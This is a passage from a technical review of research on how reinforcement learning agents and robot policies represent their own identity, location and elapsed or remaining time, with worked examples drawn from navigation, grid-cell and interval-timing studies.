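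### Four identical figures

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, including the philosopher Laurie Paul and the cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Tomer Ullman, designed simple video games around this difficulty for *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). Each game has several candidates for the player's character, and the player must work out which one it is to play effectively.

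The team defines a minimal self as a representation of one's body in a specific time and place, together with the recognition of that representation as the agent. An earlier version of the study calls this recognition a "tag" on the representation. A player might represent the position of every figure on the screen and still lack the tag, which is the predicament of Lewis's two gods. The team calls the process of finding and tagging the right body self-orienting, and argues that an agent has to do it continually. In *The computational self*, Paul calls the version in games "the avatar problem" and proposes that people solve the same problem in daily life by combining what they see and feel with representations of themselves from the outside. A humanoid robot that must pick out its own body in a camera image has a similar task.

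A made-up game shows what good play involves. Suppose there are four identical figures on a grid. One moves in whichever of four directions the player presses, and the other three move in random directions. Each press rules out a given impostor with probability 3/4, so the chance that all three are ruled out after $n$ presses is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{4^n}\right)^3,$$

which is 42% after one press, 82% after two and 95% after three. An ideal player needs 1.8 presses on average, then heads for the goal. A player that doesn't search and simply steers one of the figures towards the goal will have picked the right one a quarter of the time.

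The study tested 124 people and several well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The people performed nearly optimally, while the algorithms fell far short, although they do very well at much more complex video games. De Freitas and his co-authors conclude that self-orienting helps people cope with new settings, and the earlier version of the paper recommends it as a target for engineers who want flexible agents.

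This is good evidence that agents can succeed at ordinary video games without self-orienting. An agent can master a complicated game in which it always controls the same ship at the bottom of the screen without learning how to tell which of four identical ships it controls.

### Habit or search

Deep reinforcement learning may still be able to produce self-orienting. If an agent's character always looks the same during training, learning to search for it brings no extra reward, because the agent can react to the familiar shape without using moves to search. Its failure to find itself among several candidates would then result from a lack of variety in its training, and an agent trained on many games with different characters might do much better.

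Agents trained on a single version of a game tend to do badly when the game changes. Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, trained DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on their own version of *Space Invaders* and then altered the game. DQN scored 0.51 on the original game, where 1 is a perfect score. It scored 0.31 when the objects had new colours and sizes, 0.30 when they had new images, and 0.28 when the enemies were rearranged, while random play scored 0.27. Rearranging the enemies left the player's ship unchanged, so losing track of the ship can't explain that drop. The other two drops could mean that DQN relied on how the game looked, but they may have nothing to do with self-location either.

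Jaiswal and Srivastava also built an agent that does search for itself on the screen. It looks first for an object with a unique appearance, then for one that never leaves the screen, and finally for one that moves in the same way whenever the program presses the same key. It stops as soon as one candidate remains. This agent kept a perfect score under both changes of appearance, but its score fell to 0.42 when the enemies moved. It also started with a list of the objects on the screen, whereas DQN had only pixels, so the search may not explain its better results. If several identical figures all stayed on the screen, only the key-press test would help.

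More varied training might not be enough for some networks, because an agent can identify itself by moving only if it can compare the keys it pressed with what moved afterwards. The A2C agent that Choi's team trained received the last four frames but not its own last actions. In the made-up game, a network with those inputs that pressed keys at random would receive images of four figures moving in four directions, with no record of which direction it had chosen. An agent with a recurrent state and its last action as an input would have the information it needs, and training could then vary the character's appearance, its starting place and the effect of each key from one episode to the next. If such an agent still could not find itself among unfamiliar figures, lack of variety in training would no longer be a plausible explanation.

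The comparison with people is also uneven, since adult players have years of experience with cursors, toys and their own hands. Researchers can at least control how much people practise a particular game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), participants practised one of 15 Atari games and then played a version with altered visuals or rules.

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that prior knowledge helps, whether it comes from text or from an engineer. Its 12 grid games identify objects only by colour, so a player has to discover which object it controls as well as the rules. People solved 75% of the levels, while a deep reinforcement learning agent trained separately on each level solved 28%. DeepSeek V3.2, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, solved 65% with no training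 on the games, though its instructions included general hints about how such games work. A symbolic program with hand-written knowledge of game mechanics solved 64%. However, these scores don't separate a player's ability to find itself from its ability to learn the rules or plan.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to isolating the problem. A vision-language agent, which takes in images and text, is in a simulated room with a mirror and cannot see its own body's colour directly. In one condition, it must work out which reflection its actions control and go to the cube that matches that reflection's colour. Looking for a familiar shape would not help it choose. In another condition, the agent has no visual evidence of its colour, which shows how often it would pick the right cube by luck.

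## Agents that learn where they are, 2016–2026

Unlike a game-playing agent, which sees its character from outside, a robot in a building sees only its surroundings. Engineers traditionally gave the robot a separate module to work out where it was. The standard method, simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), builds a map from the robot's sensor readings while estimating the robot's place on it. This produces an explicit position that a planner can look up.

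In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed that navigation could emerge as a by-product of learning to earn reward. Their agents moved through 3D mazes with a first-person view, without receiving their coordinates, and earned points for reaching a goal. After each success, the agent restarted at a random place and had to find the goal again. To test whether the agents' networks encoded position, the team divided each maze into 50 to 135 locations and trained a linear probe to predict an agent's location from its network's internal activity.

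The table shows how often the probe was right for the best agent of each of three kinds. The first had no memory, so the probe could read only what the network extracted from the current image. The second had an LSTM. The third had two LSTMs, received its own velocity, last action and last reward as inputs, and was also trained to predict the distance to the surfaces in view.

| Maze | No memory | LSTM | Two LSTMs, extra inputs and distance prediction |
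| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, goal moves between episodes | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, goal moves between episodes | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

Guessing would be right about 2% of the time in a small maze and less than 1% in a large one. The first column is therefore high, because the layout of each maze never changed and the agent could recognise places by sight. When the goal moved, the plain LSTM added almost nothing to that. The third agent's state did hold more than the current image revealed. After a restart the probe was unsure of the location, and it became more certain as the agent saw more of the maze. However, the table has no untrained network for comparison. (Some of Mirowski's other agents also learned to predict whether they had returned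 to an earlier spot, from labels computed from position, which makes their self-location partly built in.)

In the I-shaped maze, the third agent scored 269 points to the plain LSTM's 203, although its position was harder to decode. The maze has four arms, and the moves that lead to one arm also lead to the arm diagonally opposite. Mirowski and colleagues found that a closely related agent's memory states for two such arms fell into the same cluster. An agent may not keep track of which of two places it is in when the task doesn't require it.

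### One campus, 2,099 places

Bruce, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Deployable Navigation Policies at Kilometer Scale from a Single Traversal*, applied the idea to a real robot. They drove it once around a university campus, including seven floors of two buildings, and turned the recording into a network of 2,099 places about a metre apart. An agent then trained in the recording. It saw the camera image for its current place and an image of the goal, and received one point for reaching the goal.

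A linear probe on the agent's LSTM state picked the right place about 60% of the time, compared with about 1 in 2,000 for guessing. At the start of an episode, the probe's uncertainty about the place and the policy's uncertainty about the next action fell together, as expected if the agent was working out where it was. As in the mazes, the agent received no coordinates, but the images contained much evidence about position.

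Three weeks later, the policy guided the real robot to a fixed goal in 10 of 11 trials, with a person carrying out its commands. In one trial the robot travelled 375 metres, although the shortest route was 139 metres. It doubled back over a stretch where the probe's estimate was much less sharp than at nearly the same spot in the recording. Bruce and colleagues suggest that poorer localisation, caused by people in view and raindrops on the lens, may explain the detour. The evidence is correlational, since the same changes in the image could have disrupted the policy directly. The agent had learned to localise on only one campus, and the experiment did not test whether it could do so elsewhere.

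### Adding up one's own movements

Vision makes these results hard to interpret, because a picture of a familiar corridor already gives away the location. Researchers later removed it altogether in blind navigation agents. The alternative to recognising a place is path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's own movements:

$$\hat{p}_t = p_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} v_s\,\Delta t$$

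Here $p_0$ is the starting position, $v_s$ is the velocity at step $s$ and $\Delta t$ is the duration of each step. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts unless something corrects it.

Many neuroscientists think that mammals do this with the help of grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. One cell therefore leaves the location ambiguous, but cells with different spacings can resolve it together. In one dimension, suppose three groups of cells have firing patterns that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 metres. A position of 23 metres has the remainders 2, 3 and 3, a combination that does not recur for 60 metres. The code also makes routes easy to compute. A goal at 30 metres has the remainders 0, 2 and 0. Subtracting the first set from the second, and wrapping round where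 necessary, gives 1, 3 and 2. The only number below 60 with those remainders is 7, the distance in metres to the goal.

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) tested whether a network would develop a grid-like code for location. They gave 100 recurrent units the speed and direction of a simulated animal and trained the network to output the animal's x and y coordinates, with penalties for high activity and large weights. After training, some units responded at locations that formed a regular lattice. Others responded along a wall or in parallel bands, as some neurons in the entorhinal cortex do. The shape of the lattice depended on the shape of the arena. It was rectangular in a square arena, whereas rats' grid cells often form triangular lattices even in square boxes.

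Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, published in *Nature*, came closer to the biological pattern. Their network received velocity signals from simulated rat-like paths in a 2.2-metre square, but its target was not a pair of coordinates. It had to reproduce the activity of simulated "place cells", each of which responds most strongly near its own centre $\mu_i$:

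$$c_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The network also had to reproduce head-direction signals. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained one. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units had significantly hexagonal patterns. The team retrained the network 100 times and found grid-like units every time, averaging 23% of the layer. No grid-like units appeared without regularisation, such as randomly silencing half of that layer's units during training.

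Both studies trained their networks to output position. The list of place-cell activities is only another way of writing $x$, so the networks carried position, as expected. In the terms used here, their self-location was built in, and only the lattice format in which they stored it emerged.

### What silencing the grid-like units did

Banino and colleagues then put their network inside a reinforcement learning agent. The network kept learning from place-cell targets, now with noisy velocities and occasional visual corrections. It passed its code for the current location to a second LSTM, which chose the actions. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the system stored the code for that location and gave it to the second LSTM on later trips.

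This let the researchers intervene directly. When they replaced the stored goal code with the code for a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled, although there was no goal there, which showed that the policy used the goal code. An agent trained without the goal code did no better than a standard reinforcement learning agent with no grid network.

The evidence for the grid-like units in particular is weaker. The table gives average scores after the team silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code. The agent earned 10 points each time it reached the goal.

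| Units silenced | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| The most grid-like | 126.1 |
| Chosen at random | 152.5 |
| Non-grid units with patchy responses | 151.7 |

Silencing the most grid-like units thus made the agent lose between two and three extra arrivals per episode. Banino and colleagues attribute the modest effect to the agents' training with incomplete goal codes, which let them adapt to the loss. All of the silencing affected the stored record of the goal's location, not the agent's running estimate of its own position, so it provides little evidence about how much the agent relied on grid-like units to represent itself.

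### Do grids come from the task or from the target?

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the claim that grid cells emerge from learning to navigate. They trained networks to path-integrate under many settings and found that grid-like units appeared only with particular encodings of the target position. Other networks tracked position well without them. On this view, researchers who reported emergent grid cells had largely built them in through their choice of target.

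Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues replied that they had already worked out mathematically when grids should appear. Roughly, when a network must produce its targets through a simple weighted sum, its units do best to capture the main patterns of variation in those targets. If the similarity between the targets for two places depends only on how far apart the places are, those patterns are waves across the floor. An encoding in which each place cell has a raised centre and a lowered surround favours waves of one length. A further requirement that activity not fall below zero favours adding three of them,

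$$g(x) = \cos(q_1\cdot x) + \cos(q_2\cdot x) + \cos(q_3\cdot x),$$

where the $q_k$ have equal length and point in directions 60 degrees apart. The peaks of this sum form a triangular lattice. According to the reply, networks without grids mostly broke one of these conditions, so their failure confirmed the theory.

The two sides disagree about whether such conditions are a discovery about brains or a way of fitting the model to a known answer. They agree that accurate path integration doesn't guarantee grids, so the absence of a grid pattern in a trained agent isn't evidence that it has lost track of its location. Later work supports this. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtains hexagonal patterns by adding a condition on the velocity input, so that a small step changes the network's code by the same amount whichever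 way the agent moves. In its experiments, this condition was crucial across several types of network. Lepperød and colleagues (2023) attributed path integration in virtual agents to units other than the grid-like ones.

### A forager with a position label

An experiment that uses position as the training target can't show whether an agent would have learned it from reward. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study, seems at first to fill that gap. Its agents foraged in a 96-by-96 grid of cells, with a new layout each time. An agent received no coordinates and saw only the 9-by-11 patch around it and its own levels of health, food, water and energy. It earned reward for keeping those levels up, which meant finding cattle and lakes, avoiding predators and returning to places where it had eaten.

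Linear probes on the agents' recurrent state could recover position relative to the starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. They recovered egocentric position no better than chance. The study presents this as spatial memory and planning that emerged without an explicit world model.

But these agents had been trained to estimate how far they had moved from their starting point, with a penalty for errors alongside the reward. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed that penalty, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The self-location therefore came from this added training objective, and the preference for allocentric coordinates may simply reflect the allocentric training label. Decoding a future position is also weak evidence of planning, since an agent's position in 50 steps can be partly predicted from its current place and heading.

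The agents without the label did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their patterns of movement hardly changed. Either they foraged without tracking their distance from the start, or they tracked it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### A drone that could already see the boundaries

The drone policy in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* learned without position labels, from rewards for reaching a destination and avoiding other aircraft. Ridge probes recovered the drone's position from its LSTM state with scores of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But each observation included the distances to the edges of the flight area, which in a square area are the drone's coordinates, so the probes recovered information that the network had just received.

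Position from 10 steps earlier was also decodable. Position from 30 steps earlier was less so, with scores for past quantities falling to between 0.55 and 0.64. A simple baseline suggests that these lower scores need not reflect any memory of past positions. The drone flew at 1.5 metres per second and a step lasted a tenth of a second, so it could move at most 4.5 metres in 30 steps. If its positions were spread evenly over the 20-metre square, each coordinate would have a variance of $20^2/12 \approx 33$ square metres. Using the drone's current position as the guess for its earlier one would give an average squared error of at most about $4.5^2/2 \approx 10$ square metres per coordinate, and hence a score of roughly 0.7. Real flights would not cover the square evenly, so this is only a rough estimate.

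### Stopping at the right place in the dark

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used reward alone to train agents to stop at a particular place on a track. The track is 200 units long, and the agent earns a reward by stopping between 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and each "go" moves it forward at a randomly varying speed. On half the trials a signal marks the reward zone. On the others the zone is unmarked, and the agent receives its speed and a signal indicating whether it is in one of the dark boxes at the two ends of the track. The first box ends at 30, so the agent has to add up its speeds over the next 65 units to know when to stop.

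The agents learned to stop in the right place, and they still did so when the researchers halved or doubled the speeds. If they had been counting steps, they would have stopped too early at the halved speeds and too late at the doubled ones.

To find the position signal, Hawes and Nolan used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a network's activity varies most. During training, activity along the first two directions came to trace a loop that matched locations on the track. They then tested whether the agent used it. At every step, they rebuilt the network's activity as

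$$h' = \bar{h} + c_1^*u_1 + c_2^*u_2 + \sum_{k>2} c_k u_k,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activity, the $u_k$ are the directions and the $c_k$ are the current values along them. The starred values are fixed at those typical of a chosen location. This is close to the false-position test imagined earlier for the corridor agent. With the signal fixed at a location far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped on the track. With the signal fixed just before the zone or inside it, the agent stopped everywhere. The false position even affected trials with the marker, since the agent responded to the marker only when its internal signal placed it near the zone.

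This agent did not receive its position as input and was not trained on position labels. It developed a position signal during training, and changing that signal changed its behaviour in the predicted way. No other agent in this section meets all of these conditions.

Hawes and Nolan also examined how the network keeps the estimate accurate. They split its matrix of recurrent weights into a sum of simple parts, or modes, ordered by strength:

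$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vectors $u_i$ here belong to the weights, although the first two nearly match the directions above. The two strongest modes carry the position signal. With only the first five modes, the network still earned more than 75% of its rewards at the speeds it had trained on. At half those speeds, a network with 128 modes earned none without the marker. The weaker modes correct errors. When the researchers changed the speed for a single step, the full network's position signal went wrong but recovered on the next step, while the signal in a network reduced to two modes did not recover.

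A two-dimensional version of the task gave similar results, though its input contained more information about position because it included heading and nearby boundaries. Agents with 64 modes could still earn the maximum reward, but they took less efficient routes and their location was harder to decode.

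## Elapsed time and episode limits, 2017–2026

An agent on a dark track has to add up its speeds to work out its position. Tracking elapsed time is easier, because the agent only has to add one at every step. Time is as much a part of the agent's situation as position, because under a fixed time limit the agent should act differently in the same scene early and late in an episode.

This example uses the same corridor of ten cells, with the agent in cell 4. Cell 10 holds a reward of 50 and cell 2 a reward of 20, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, and standing still subtracts nothing.

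| Steps left | Head for cell 10 | Head for cell 2 | Stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 44 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 18 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With ten steps left, the agent should walk to the large reward. With three left it can't get there, so it should take the small one, and with one left it should save its energy. If the agent is in cell 4 and can't tell whether it has ten steps left or three, each equally likely, it has to go the same way in both cases. Heading right earns an average of 20.5 and heading left earns 18, while an agent that knew how many steps were left would earn 31.

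### Time left as part of the state

Control theorists had known for decades that the best action before a deadline depends on the time left. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked this. Popular benchmarks cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps without giving the agent the number remaining.

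Their argument concerns the value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. With a limit of $T$ steps, it needs the remaining time as a second input:

$$v_\pi(s, T-t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Agents commonly learn this function by bootstrapping, which means correcting one estimate using another. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent moves its old estimate towards $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$. If the episode has ended, it moves the estimate towards $r$ alone.

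If the agent doesn't know the remaining time, these corrections conflict. Suppose it steps right from cell 4 to cell 5, which is worth 45 when there is time to reach the large reward. Ignoring discounting, the correction pulls the value of cell 4 towards −1 + 45 = 44. If the same step is the last one, the correction pulls the value towards −1. The agent can't distinguish the two cases, which is another example of partial observability, so its estimate settles somewhere in between. The apparent risk of a sudden end also depends on what the agent does. An agent that stays in its starting cell for all $T$ steps sees the episode end there once in $T$ steps, while one that always leaves immediately never sees it end there.

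Pardo and colleagues also describe a task that no agent can master without information about time. The agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or jump into a trap that gives a reward of 1 on entry and a penalty of 1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell which step is last does best never to jump.

In another of their tasks, a driver behind a queue of cars must cover nine slots to reach an exit. Waiting advances the car one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% risk of a crash. With one slot to go and ten steps left, waiting succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, so there is no reason to risk a crash. With one step left, overtaking is the better choice. The agent that received the remaining time learned to adjust its risks this way, while the ordinary agents settled on various fixed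 mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

The team then compared ordinary PPO with a version that received the remaining time as an extra input, using 19 simulated control tasks with ten training runs each. The extra input improved results on several tasks. Often the two versions performed similarly at first, but the ordinary one levelled off once it could survive until the time limit. Without discounting, ordinary PPO's performance often collapsed. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the agent with the extra input learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out to gain distance, since falling no longer mattered.

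This is good evidence that the policy uses the remaining time, but engineers supplied that information. Agents without this input often do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest this may be because the limit is so distant that agents rarely reach it, or because something they observe, such as the distance covered, reveals the time.

### Limits that exist only in training

Engineers often cut training into short episodes only so that the agent starts from many different situations. The agent should then learn to act as though the episode would continue, since a hopping robot that ends with a dive is no use if it is supposed to keep going. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping in this case, which means that when a time limit ends an episode, the agent still adds the estimated value of the state it has reached. It leaves that value out only when the task itself has ended, for instance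 because the robot fell.

If a robot earns a reward of 1 per step forever and the discount factor is 0.99, its state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When a time limit cuts the episode off, bootstrapping gives the correct target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while treating the cutoff as a real ending gives a target of 1. With bootstrapping, a hopper trained in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

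An agent should represent the time left when the time limit is part of its task, and ignore it when the limit is only there to make training convenient. The agent's observations don't have to differ between the two cases, because the engineer makes the distinction in the training rule.

### A counter in memory and a clock made of gaze

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), from DeepMind, tested whether an agent would learn to keep time if nobody gave it a clock. It used a task that neuroscientists use with people and monkeys. The agent looks at a screen and moves its gaze in small steps. A red cue flashes, and a yellow cue flashes 10 to 100 frames later. The agent must then let the same amount of time pass before its gaze reaches a target. It earns a reward if the two intervals match closely enough.

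An agent with an LSTM learned to do this almost perfectly and also reproduced intervals it had not seen in training. Activity along the LSTM's main direction of variation rose steadily after the red cue, fell after the yellow cue, and returned to its starting level when the same amount of time had passed again. For an interval of 40 frames, a counter that worked this way would reach 40 at the yellow cue and return to zero at frame 80. The agent's gaze hardly moved during the first interval, so it must have used memory to measure the time.

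However, an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights learned the task equally well. As in the earlier experiment with a remembered bit, the recurrent weights didn't need training. Deverett and colleagues did not alter the counter to see whether the response changed with it.

An agent with no memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately, and it did worse on unfamiliar intervals. After the red cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path across the screen. When the yellow cue flashed, the gaze left that path and followed another to the target. The longer the first interval, the further the gaze had travelled and the longer it then took to reach the target. The agent could see where it was looking, so the position of its gaze indicated how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues compare this to rats that learn to time an interval by repeating a fixed routine of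 movements.

A probe could presumably decode elapsed time from the memoryless agent's network, but the agent keeps time through its behaviour, by moving its gaze along a path. Shifting its gaze to a different point on that path should make it respond early or late. The same shift should have little effect on the timing of the agent with memory if it is made while that agent measures the first interval.

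### Time cells without a timing task

In animals, neuroscientists have found "time cells", which fire at particular moments during a delay, and "ramping cells", whose activity rises or falls steadily. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, looked for units that behave like either kind of cell in LSTM agents. One set of 50 agents had to judge which of two signals lasted longer. Another set had to remember whether a signal appeared on the left or the right, which requires no timing.

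Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both sets of agents, with more ramping cells in the timing task. In untrained networks, almost every unit met the criteria for a time cell, but none met those for a ramping cell. The presence of time cells therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned to time anything. Ramping cells seem to result from training, though not necessarily from a need to keep time.

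Lin and colleagues traced the ramping to the value function. When they gave agents one network for estimating value and another for choosing actions, ramping units appeared in the first but rarely in the second. Discounting offers a simple explanation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.67 when it is 40 steps away, and this value rises towards 1 as the reward gets closer. A network that tracks this value has to represent a quantity that rises with time, even if the policy doesn't need to track time to choose actions.

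They also tested whether the agents used these units. Switching off time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units reduced performance by about the same amount. This is a weak test because time cells and ramping cells were much more common than in animals, so a random selection would have included many of them. In the timing task, a probe could read elapsed time as accurately on trials the agent got wrong as on trials it got right. The errors must have arisen elsewhere, perhaps in comparing the two durations.

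In another version of the memory task, agents could walk around a small arena during the delay. Their units carried significant information about location, but not about time separately from location. Activity that appears to track time may therefore partly track location, much as the memoryless agent had used its position as a clock.

### Every fourth frame

In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to watch a video and press a button on every fourth frame. Its LSTM developed oscillations that repeated every four frames, and the units that most influenced the button press peaked when a press was due. Agents trained on intervals of two, three or five frames developed oscillations with matching periods.

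The team did not try to disrupt the oscillations, but they tested the trained agent on a blank video, and it earned the maximum score. Every frame of a blank video is the same, so only the agent's recurrent state could distinguish the fourth frame from the third. This shows that the agent timed its presses with an internal clock, although it doesn't show which units the clock depends on. Agents trained on blank videos from the start never learned the task. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a coherent video to develop its clock but can then use the clock without one.

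The clock is also narrower than a counter. An oscillation that repeats every four frames is in the same state at frames 4, 8 and 12. It can tell the agent when to press, but not how long the video has been running. The oscillation and the DeepMind agent's counter need not conflict, since each suits its own task. (The analysis also covered only the network that chose actions, where Lin and colleagues had likewise found oscillations and few ramps.)

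### Clocks that engineers installed

Ordinary recurrent networks have to learn each timescale more or less separately. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, instead built the clock by hand. Each unit in the first layer of their memory decays at its own fixed rate $s$:

$$\frac{dF(s;t)}{dt} = -sF(s;t) + f(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the input. After a brief signal, the fast units fade quickly and the slow ones linger, so the pattern across units shows how long ago the signal came. A second layer, also with fixed weights, converts this pattern into a row of units that peak one after another.

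The peaks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Eight units covering 1 to 1,000 steps peak at about 1, 2.7, 7, 19, 52, 139, 373 and 1,000 steps. Making a delay 2.7 times longer therefore moves the activity along by one unit, whether the original delay was short or long. As expected, agents with this memory learned to classify intervals of 30 to 48 steps about as quickly as intervals of 300 to 480 steps, whereas the learning speed of LSTM agents depended on the scale.

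Kabir and colleagues found units resembling time cells in their own agents, in LSTM agents and in agents with a simpler recurrent network. Their own agents were bound to have them because the second layer consists of such units, and training only taught the agents to use them.

Lourenco, Wahlberg and Ventura (2019), in *Teaching robots to perceive time*, estimated elapsed time from the changing readings of a simulated robot's laser scanner. If readings become less alike in a predictable way as the time between them grows, a program can infer the most likely interval from them. The robot then used the estimate to learn to classify intervals as short or long. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) instead describes a robot memory that receives the measured time between consecutive observations.

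### Soup with a hidden timer

These studies used different tasks, so their agents are hard to compare. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of tasks in a kitchen on a small grid. The agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for soup and delivers it. The agent can't see the oven's timer.

In the simplest task, the soup takes 4 to 24 steps, and trying the oven too early has no penalty, so an agent can succeed without any sense of time by trying it continually. The memoryless agent did roughly this. Most agents with recurrent memory waited instead, and those with larger memories waited longer when the soup took longer, although the task did not reward waiting.

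The team counted the different sequences of moves that agents made while waiting, to test whether they timed the wait with a fixed routine. Recurrent agents used many sequences, which the team takes as evidence of an internal clock. But the count includes sequences from different starting positions, so an agent that paced up and down from one start and side to side from another would appear to have no routine, even though it was using its movements as a clock both times.

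In a harder task, the reward depends on elapsed time. The oven runs for a short or long interval before showing that the soup is ready, and the agent must take the soup to the counter that matches the interval. Among training runs in which agents learned to deliver soup, LSTM agents with larger memories passed the timing test in 98% to 100% of cases, compared with 8% for the memoryless agent. Behaviour may have been less useful for tracking time here because a kitchen of five cells by three has few places to stand, whereas a gaze can follow a long path across a screen.

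Recurrent agents could also time two ovens that started at different moments, succeeding about 79% of the time, but their success rate fell to about 25% with three ovens. They tracked the oven they had started themselves better than those that started on their own. Pednekar and colleagues did not examine or alter the networks' internal activity, so the benchmark does not show how the larger recurrent agents keep time.

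### Waiting mistaken for work

The clearest intervention on an agent's clock comes from robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations rather than to maximize reward. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that must pick up and place a cube a given number of times, then press a button. The policy's memory holds 32 time-stamped frames, spread evenly over the episode so far.

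The policy normally succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes. When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, it succeeded in only 16, nearly always failing because it pressed the button too soon. The pauses did almost no harm when the frames recorded during them were kept out of the memory. The researchers then removed the pauses and changed only the time stamps. Multiplying them by 1.5 cut successes to 18, and every failure was an early press. Halving them made the robot repeat the movement too many times. The policy was evidently using elapsed time to judge how many repetitions it had completed, which works well in the demonstrations because time alone predicts that number 89% of the time.

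Removing the time stamps, which engineers had supplied, did not solve the problem. A policy trained without them still succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes with pauses, because frames from the pauses took up room in its memory. The more of the memory these frames filled, the worse the policy did. Zhang and An reduced this effect by collapsing each run of unchanged frames into a single frame.

### How long has passed and how long is left

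The robot mistakenly treated elapsed time as a measure of how close it was to finishing. The two are easy to confuse because, when the episode limit is fixed, one can be calculated from the other. If every episode lasts 100 steps, an agent that has counted 40 can calculate that 60 remain. If half the episodes last 50 steps and half last 100, either 10 or 60 steps remain after the agent has counted 40. Once it has counted 51, it can be sure that 49 remain.

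Elapsed time can also be useless for predicting when an episode will end. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that an endless task with discounting is equivalent to one that ends at random. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of ending at each step. The expected time left is then always about 100 steps, however long the agent has been running.

The interval-timing experiments all concern elapsed time. Their agents timed a delay between cues, the gap between button presses or the cooking of soup, and none had to change its behaviour because the episode was about to end. The agents that did so, such as the diving hopper, received the remaining time as an input. (Engineers can also tell a language-model agent its time limit in words, as in *Timely Machine* (2026).)

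Researchers could use the task with the trap to distinguish information about elapsed time from information about time left. Suppose an agent with memory but no clock trains on ten-step episodes and learns to jump on the tenth step. If the researchers then extend the episodes to 15 steps without any signal, an agent that has learned only to count to ten will still jump on the tenth step, gain 1 and lose 5. An agent that receives the time left can wait until the fifteenth. An agent without that input could do the same only if it observed a sign that the end was near and had learned what the sign meant.

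## Telling self from others in multi-agent games, 2018–2026

An agent with ten steps left needs to represent that the steps are its own only if there are other agents in the episode. In capture the flag, for example, a player who learns that somebody is carrying a flag should run home if it is the carrier, escort the carrier if a teammate has the flag, and chase the carrier if an opponent has it.

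An agent with first-person input often doesn't have to learn to tell itself from others, because information about each arrives separately. A robot's network receives the robot's own joint angles through dedicated inputs, while other players appear only as figures in view. Training can then attach a different response to each set of inputs. An agent that responds correctly to "mine" and "theirs" may therefore hold two unrelated variables, with nothing that marks one of them as being about itself. A humanoid that has to pick out its own body in a camera image lacks this separation.

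To see what more there could be, let $x_{\text{me}}$ be 1 when the agent has the flag and 0 otherwise, let $x_{\text{mate}}$ be the same for its teammate, and suppose that they contribute to the network's state as

$$z = x_{\text{me}}\,a + x_{\text{mate}}\,b + \dots$$

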